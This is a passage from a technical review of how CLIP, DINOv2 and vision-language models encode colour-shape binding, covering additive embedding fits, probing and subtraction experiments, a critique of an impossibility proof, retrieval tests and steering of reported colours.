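|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, CLEVR | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, CLEVR | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, CLEVR | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, flat version of CLEVR | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Uselis and colleagues suggest that objects that share a value interfere with each other. This could happen if a second red object changes the embedding less than the first does. Subtracting a full "red cube" vector from the embedding of a scene with two red objects would then also remove some of the other object's redness. This fits their finding that smaller edits often work better in such scenes.

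PUG:SPARE has no scenes with a repeated colour or animal. Its 12 colours and 8 animals allow 12 × 11 × 8 × 7 = 7,392 scenes without repeats, which is exactly the number in the dataset. The 576 CLEVR scenes do include repeats, but their R² is almost the same, at 0.83 with position. The average fit can therefore be good even when most swaps fail in a large minority of scenes.

### Subtracting concepts and objects

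The subtraction test described earlier for single concepts also covered whole objects, which helps locate the component that encodes the pairing of colour and animal. The concept probe detects which colours and animals are present. The object probe is correct only if both objects in the scene score higher than every absent combination.

| Subtracted from the embedding | CLIP: concepts / objects | Untrained: concepts / objects |
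|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.76 / 0.71 |
| Vectors of the scene's concept values | 0.05 / 0.85 | 0.06 / 0.66 |
| Vectors of the scene's objects | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.00 |

When the additive concept part is removed from CLIP's embeddings, a linear probe can no longer name the colours, but it can still pick out the objects. The remaining component, which depends on the combination of concepts, is therefore linearly readable by itself.

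The drop from 0.94 to 0.05 is less informative because the subtraction nearly guarantees it. Subtracting the average effect of "red" gives scenes with and without red nearly the same mean embedding, and a linear probe cannot learn to separate groups with equal means. The untrained encoder shows the same pattern, but training raises object accuracy before any subtraction from 0.71 to 0.96.

The control with randomly reassigned values also introduces a bias. Each value has one fixed substitute, so the control subtracts the same wrong vector from every red scene, and a probe can use that shift to identify red scenes. This would explain why the control raised CLIP's concept accuracy.

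### Predicting objects the formula has not seen

The object vectors described so far came from scenes that contain the object. Uselis and colleagues next tested whether they could predict an object's contribution from its colour and shape alone. They trained small neural networks to map the concept values of a scene to its CLIP embedding, using between 10% and 90% of the possible objects, and tested them on scenes containing only withheld objects. They then used the same kinds of probe to decode concepts and objects from the predicted embeddings.

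The best results for concepts were 0.97 with CLIP's image embeddings and 1.00 with its text embeddings. The best results for objects were 0.17 and 0.21, respectively. Replacing the networks with decision-tree methods did not improve the results, and DINOv2 did slightly worse than CLIP.

An accuracy of 0.17 is about chance level. Two colours and two shapes make four possible objects, two of which are present, and a random ranking puts those two on top one time in six. Although the networks predicted the concepts almost perfectly, they therefore learned essentially nothing general about how CLIP's image encoder combines them. Finding out what CLIP adds for a red cube beyond "red" and "cube" requires showing it images of red cubes.

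### Why a good fit and failed matching are compatible

A short calculation shows why probes can find the pairing while captions can't. Call the two scenes A and B. CLIP can choose the right caption for both only if

(image A − image B) · (caption A − caption B) > 0.

The concept vectors cancel in both brackets because A and B contain the same values. If scenes are sums of objects without strong position effects, each bracket is an interaction vector, one from the image encoder and one from the text encoder. Matching then depends entirely on whether these two small components agree, which R² does not measure. Even with an R² of 0.84 for images and 0.92 for captions, the brackets could be at right angles to each other, and CLIP then couldn't choose both captions correctly.

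Uselis and colleagues argue that the encoders disagree because neither has learned a simple rule. If each encoder stores its own extra component for every combination, nothing makes the two encoders agree on combinations that are rare in training. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A direct test would measure the cosines between the image and text interaction vectors before and after applying the linear map that Koishigarina and colleagues trained. Withholding red cubes while training the map would also show whether the map learns a rule or aligns familiar combinations one at a time.

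### Models that learn to multiply

Single-vector embeddings can represent binding in a general way. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch with a contrastive loss. One transformer read a scene of up to two objects as a list of symbols, and the other read a query for a single concept value or a whole object. Each produced a vector of 512 numbers, and cosine similarity measured how well the two vectors matched, as in CLIP.

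The models learned to recognise objects absent from training if training covered enough of the others. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to almost perfect as coverage increased from 30% to 40%.

The researchers then compared formulas for predicting these embeddings from concept values. Using a sum of concept vectors, they could identify the concepts but not the unseen objects. When they added entry-by-entry products of vectors to the sum, they could identify the objects as well.

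In an example with one coordinate, let red and cube have the value 1, and blue and sphere the value −1. The products for a red cube and a blue sphere are both 1, so a scene containing both objects gets 2. The products for a blue cube and a red sphere are both −1, so their scene gets −2. All four objects use the same two colour values and two shape values, so the rule also applies to a combination that was absent from training. A linear probe can still read the result, even though the embedding is no longer additive in colour and shape.

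The best-fitting formula multiplies all the values in the scene together. It can distinguish the pairings only because the first and second objects have separate sets of vectors. With a single set, changing the pairings would only reorder the same four factors, so the product would be the same and the formula would have the bag-of-words problem.

Among roughly 500 models with different settings, those that generalised better also fitted this formula better. CLIP and DINOv2 did not fit it. The formula predicted the concepts in their embeddings, but object accuracy on withheld objects stayed near zero.

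The training conditions were much more favourable than CLIP's. The queries included wrong answers made by swapping attributes between objects, so the loss directly penalised wrong pairings. A batch of web captions rarely contains both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". The symbols were also grouped by object, with markers at the start and end of each. A version trained on images of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results, so the grouping isn't essential. Training the same models without the swapped answers would show whether an ordinary contrastive loss can produce the rule.

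### The argument that binding is impossible

Kang and colleagues claim to prove that no CLIP-like space can both recognise objects and bind attributes to them. Their space consists of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity, as does the space of the models that Uselis and colleagues trained. The two results rest on different assumptions about how attributes combine with objects, which may explain why they seem to conflict.

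In their proof, Kang and colleagues require an image of a car and a ball to be more similar to the captions "car" and "ball" than to the caption for any other object. They turn this requirement into a maximisation problem, whose solution is the sum of the car and ball embeddings, scaled to length one. They then assume that "red" shifts the embedding of either object by the same vector, a multiple of the caption embedding for "red". Exchanging the colours of the car and the ball then only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the image embedding stays the same.

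Neither step follows from the requirements. The first requirement is an inequality, which many embeddings satisfy without being the maximum. The assumption about "red", which the paper calls strong, amounts to assuming additivity, so it already contains the conclusion.

In a simple counterexample, every object and every attribute has its own axis, with small values for attributes. One more small coordinate is positive for "red car, black ball" and negative for "black car, red ball", and every embedding is scaled to length one. These embeddings satisfy all the paper's conditions for recognising objects and binding attributes. If the captions use the same coordinates, the correct caption also gets the higher score.

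Kang and colleagues try to relax their assumption by adding random noise to each attribute's shift. In their simulations, the embeddings of the two scenes still had a cosine similarity of about 1. But their condition for binding requires only that the similarity be below 1, and because CLIP multiplies similarities by up to 100, small differences can decide a match.

The additivity assumption doesn't hold for the models trained from scratch, because they learned products. It doesn't hold exactly for CLIP either, since a probe can identify the cube's colour 96% of the time, which would be impossible if exchanging the colours left the embedding unchanged. The argument describes a purely additive model, but CLIP is close enough to one that the argument still describes many of CLIP's errors.

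Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't fix them, but Koishigarina and colleagues' linear map contradicts this. Kang and colleagues' supporting experiments tested spatial relations instead of attributes. In those experiments, a fine-tuned CLIP and a small network given both the image and text embeddings stayed near chance. Their solution compares every text token with every image patch and trains a small convolutional network on the resulting grid, which raised accuracy on CLEVR-bind from 20% to 40%. This improvement fits Huang and colleagues' finding that the patch tokens hold nearly all the binding information.

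### When averaging objects harms retrieval

Object vectors add up well in reconstructions, but Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* that they make poor search queries. They embedded a separate phrase for each object, such as "large red rubber sphere", and averaged the embeddings into one query. On 1,000 CLEVR-style scenes, the right image appeared among the top ten results 9.4% of the time, compared with 23.0% when CLIP embedded the whole description. On photographs from Visual Genome, the rates were 20.8% for the averaged query and 25.9% for the whole description.

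The averaged vectors came from captions, but the successful reconstructions used image vectors to predict image embeddings. The search therefore also depends on agreement between the text and image encoders, and binding fails between the two. Objects in these scenes also often share a size or material, and swaps work badly when attribute values repeat.

Prakash and colleagues raised the rate to 68.2% by matching objects individually. But they represented the objects in each candidate image by phrases from its annotations, so their method compares text with text and shows little about image embeddings. Their baseline figures for SigLIP and CLIP are also identical, which suggests an error in the tables, so all their results need replication.

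### Global geometry and binding

Some measures of embedding geometry have no relation to binding. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, tested whether 26 vision encoders could match images by the positions of their shapes. A query might show a circle to the left of a square, and the encoder had to give the highest cosine similarity to the candidate with the same arrangement. The query and the correct candidate shared no colours. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

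CLIP and SigLIP reached about 13% accuracy, while the best encoders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, reached about 44%. Barlow Twins and VICReg learn from images alone, with a loss that discourages different coordinates of the embedding from carrying the same information. Three measures of how evenly embeddings spread through the space correlated weakly with accuracy (0.02 to 0.11).

A different measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.69. It describes how many independent changes to the pixels affect the embedding. Chung and Kim estimate the strengths σ of these effects and compute

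(Σσ)² / Σσ².

The measure is 4 when four effects are equally strong and near 1 when one effect dominates. It also correlated at 0.69 with the accuracy of 13 CLIP variants on SugarCrepe, a benchmark of photographs with subtly wrong captions. On the matching task, though, the three best encoders are also the only ResNet-50s in the study, so part of that correlation could come from the architecture.

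Chung and Kim measured only spread, so their weak correlations leave open whether additive structure is related to binding. An embedding can fill its space evenly with or without constant shifts. The task also uses cosine similarity between whole images, so low accuracy doesn't mean that a trained probe would fail. Measuring the additive fit of shape and position in the same 26 encoders would test that relationship directly.

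### Steering colours and shapes in generative models

The swaps in CLIP change an embedding and check it against other embeddings. In generative models, researchers can also check what the model reports seeing. Savietto and colleagues did this with the three models whose hues they had mapped, by editing the image tokens that the encoder passes to the language model. To change concept A into concept B, they altered every token h to

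h + (h · a)(b − a),

where a and b are the unit vectors of the two concepts. The edit removes the token's component along a and inserts one of equal size along b.

Savietto and colleagues obtained the colour vectors from images of single coloured shapes, using the same averaging method as for the hues. They then tried to change the reported colour of objects in 60 photographs. The table gives the share of successful changes, along with results for vectors taken from trained probes.

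| Vectors and task | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in photographs, averages | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour in photographs, probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Coloured shapes, averages | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Coloured shapes, probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

For the coloured shapes, the model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unchanged. Averages worked far better than probes in every case, probably because a probe can rely on directions that the rest of the model hardly uses.

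Across 36 coloured shapes, two objects that shared a colour or shape had more similar vectors than two that shared neither, and the particular colour or shape made little difference. Savietto and colleagues used these similarities to predict errors in a search task, in which the model had to say whether a particular coloured shape appeared among 2 to 40 objects. Accuracy fell as the most similar distractor became more like the target. The correlations were −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

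These correlations probably overstate the role of vector overlap. They use average accuracies for groups of trials, which hides the variation between individual trials. Images with more objects are also more likely to contain a distractor similar to the target, and they are harder for other reasons. Repeating the analysis with a fixed number of objects would separate the effect of overlap from the effect of the number of objects.

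For contrastive encoders, the steering results support the general point that a direction averaged from simple rendered shapes can control how a model describes photographs. They are much weaker evidence about binding in a single embedding, because a generative model receives 256 tokens for each of these images, and different tokens can describe different objects. One token can contain "red" plus "square" and another "green" plus "circle", so an additive code within each token keeps the pairs apart. CLIP pools its patch vectors into one vector, where the same additive code would lose the pairing. One could measure how much of the pairing reaches the final embedding by applying the same edit to CLIP's patch vectors before pooling and then scoring captions with swapped attributes.
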